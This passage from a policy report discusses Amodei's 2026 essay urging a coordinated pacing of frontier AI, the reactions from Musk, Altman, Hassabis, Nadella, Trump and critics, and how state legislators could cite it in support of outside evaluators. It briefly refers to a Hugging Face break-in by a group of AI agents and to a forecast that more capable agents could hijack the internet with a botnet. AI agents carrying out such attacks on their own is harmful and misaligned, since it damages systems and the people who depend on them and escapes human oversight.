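
The five legislators also conceded that coordinated efforts to pace AI development were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". They presented the pact as an addition to government action, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond. None of their three laws limits how fast a company may develop its models. Disclosure could help outsiders see that a company was moving too fast, but the sponsors evidently no longer expected that to be enough.

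### Amodei's essay and the replies

Nine days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) made a similar case at greater length in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had changed his mind about speed because AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because he had seen from the Hugging Face break-in what a group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally badly behaved group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

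This warning is much easier to connect to a state bill than the extinction statement was. Amodei described the kind of unsupervised cyberattack that the state laws cover, and he gave a date and estimated a cost far above their $1 billion threshold, though his forecast could easily be wrong.

He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and he asked governments to require it of other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. This would need government support because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. The third step was to try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

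Amodei wrote in his essay that pausing had made "little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. A legislator who used both the essay and the Future of Life Institute's pause letter would therefore be citing sources that disagree about pausing in 2023.

Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, replied, "Dario is right." Altman agreed about pacing and promised to let in independent evaluators too. The next day he wrote that OpenAI would still welcome a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements for frontier AI", but saw no need to wait for legislation before starting work, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and linked it to Google DeepMind's call for an industry-wide standards body, according to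 Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported independent auditors but did not want a handful of organisations to control AI.

Doubts about whether executives were speaking against their own interest returned at once. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. But he noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public, and he asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A leading company can gain from a rule that slows everyone down. Amodei himself wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so by his own account they would lose little commercially. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators is better evidence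 of sincerity, because the company made it before its rivals had agreed to anything.

Karpf's objection also applies to the joint statement, because the five legislators had asked the companies to negotiate their own pact. The legislators' answer was that outsiders would have to be able to verify the pact, and that governments should act as well.

The federal government did not take up the idea. In *Dario Is Right*, a commentary written that week, Grech (2026) recounts that Trump rejected pacing as a gift to China and called the premise a "sick conspiracy". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto relayed a Chinese description of Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook". State legislators had complained for more than a year that Washington would not act, and Trump's reaction strengthened that complaint.

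Outside evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that a state could most easily adopt. Of the three frontier laws, Illinois's comes closest by requiring audits, but an auditor who checks compliance once a year sees much less than an evaluator who works inside the company and can examine how it trains its models. A legislator who wanted to require the stronger version could quote Amodei in support of a measure he had asked for, which legislators quoting AI leaders had not been able to do before.
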